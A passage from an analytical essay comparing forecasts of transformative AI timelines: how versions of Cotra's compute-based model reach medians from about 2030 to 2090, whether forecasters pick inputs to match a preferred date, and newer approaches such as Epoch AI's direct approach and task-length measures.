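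Crox's write-up gives the growth rate in Davidson's original model as about 2.5-fold a year, against a measured 12-fold, which is a wider gap than Alexander reports. The 3.6-fold figure for Cotra combines two periods. She expected spending to double every six months until 2025, as Hadshar notes. Together with her other trends, that comes to about sevenfold growth a year, dropping to 2.6-fold after 2025. Her five-year forecast was therefore less than one order of magnitude too low, and most of the disagreement over dates concerns what happens after 2025.

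Growth of 10.7-fold a year also cannot continue through all 13 orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution medians. Crox expected electricity to become a serious constraint at around 10^29 FLOP of actual computation and training data at around 10^30, and he built a slowdown into his scenarios. If growth slows before anyone trains a transformative model, the weights on the larger requirements will matter more again.

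### Whether people chose the answer first

People using some version of Cotra's model have arrived at medians sixty years apart.

| Version | What changed | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' inputs | Hardware, spending and algorithms | About 2090 |
| Cotra, 2020 | | 2052 |
| Davidson | Automated research and rising investment | 2043 |
| Hobbhahn, best guess | Weights, model size and trends | 2036 |
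| Kokotajlo | The compute requirement | About 2030 |
| Crox | Davidson's growth rates and requirement | About 2030 |

This flexibility made Yudkowsky suspect that people choose their date first. Kokotajlo had praised the same flexibility in his comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*. He thought the framework assumed almost nothing, since even someone who considered data the real bottleneck could express that view by raising the requirement. He also thought people shouldn't average the framework's output with other forecasts, because they could include all their views on timing as inputs.

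A framework that can represent every view can't rule any of them out. Kokotajlo partly conceded this when he told Yudkowsky that intuition was still central to his own modelling.

The superforecasters' answers are the best evidence against the strongest form of the complaint. They answered separate questions about prices, spending and algorithms, and the model's forecast from those answers was much more aggressive than their own beliefs. In the tournament, their median estimate was a 2.75% chance that annual economic growth would exceed 15% by 2100, while the model gave a 60% chance of transformative AI by the same year. Those aren't quite the same event, but nobody choosing inputs to match the first number would have got the second.

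Hobbhahn said he worked in a similar order, writing down his disagreements with Cotra before working out how they changed the forecast. He said he would have published longer timelines if that had been the result. His account is harder to check, because he knew which direction each change would push the date.

Some of the model's inputs have since been measured, which leaves forecasters less freedom in choosing them. Anyone who now enters $35 million for the largest training run of 2024 is wrong, and a forecaster who assumes that algorithms improve by 30% a year has to explain why the measured rates don't apply. The compute requirement is still open to judgment, and changing it moved Kokotajlo's forecast to 2030 and contributed most to Crox's result.

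The choice of framework can matter as much as any input. Epoch AI reviewed several forecasts and found Cotra's the most compelling of those built on a detailed account of how AI develops. Among those that reason from more general precedents, it preferred Davidson's earlier *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which has no anchors to weight and gives a median after 2100.

### What later models use instead

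Later forecasters have mostly dropped the biological quantities. Epoch AI's "direct approach" uses scaling laws for language models to estimate how much computation a model would need before its output became indistinguishable from a person's over long stretches of work. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound and reduces it by multiplying the number of orders of magnitude between it and 10^25 FLOP by 5/7, so a bound of 10^32 FLOP becomes an estimate of 10^30. The 5/7 is also a judgment, and it serves some of the same purpose as Cotra's weights. But the model uses a range of possible rates for algorithmic progress, which addresses Hobbhahn's complaint that Cotra had used fixed values.

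Other forecasters start from what existing systems can do. Crox used the share of research tasks that AI could automate, while the AI Futures team, which Kokotajlo leads, has used the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Alexander reports the team's guess that AI would begin to improve itself in earnest once it could handle tasks lasting a few weeks to a few months. Forecasters can track progress towards that threshold with each new model, which they couldn't do with the 2020 compute requirement. They still have to decide where to put the threshold, and the tasks used to measure AI don't closely match real work.
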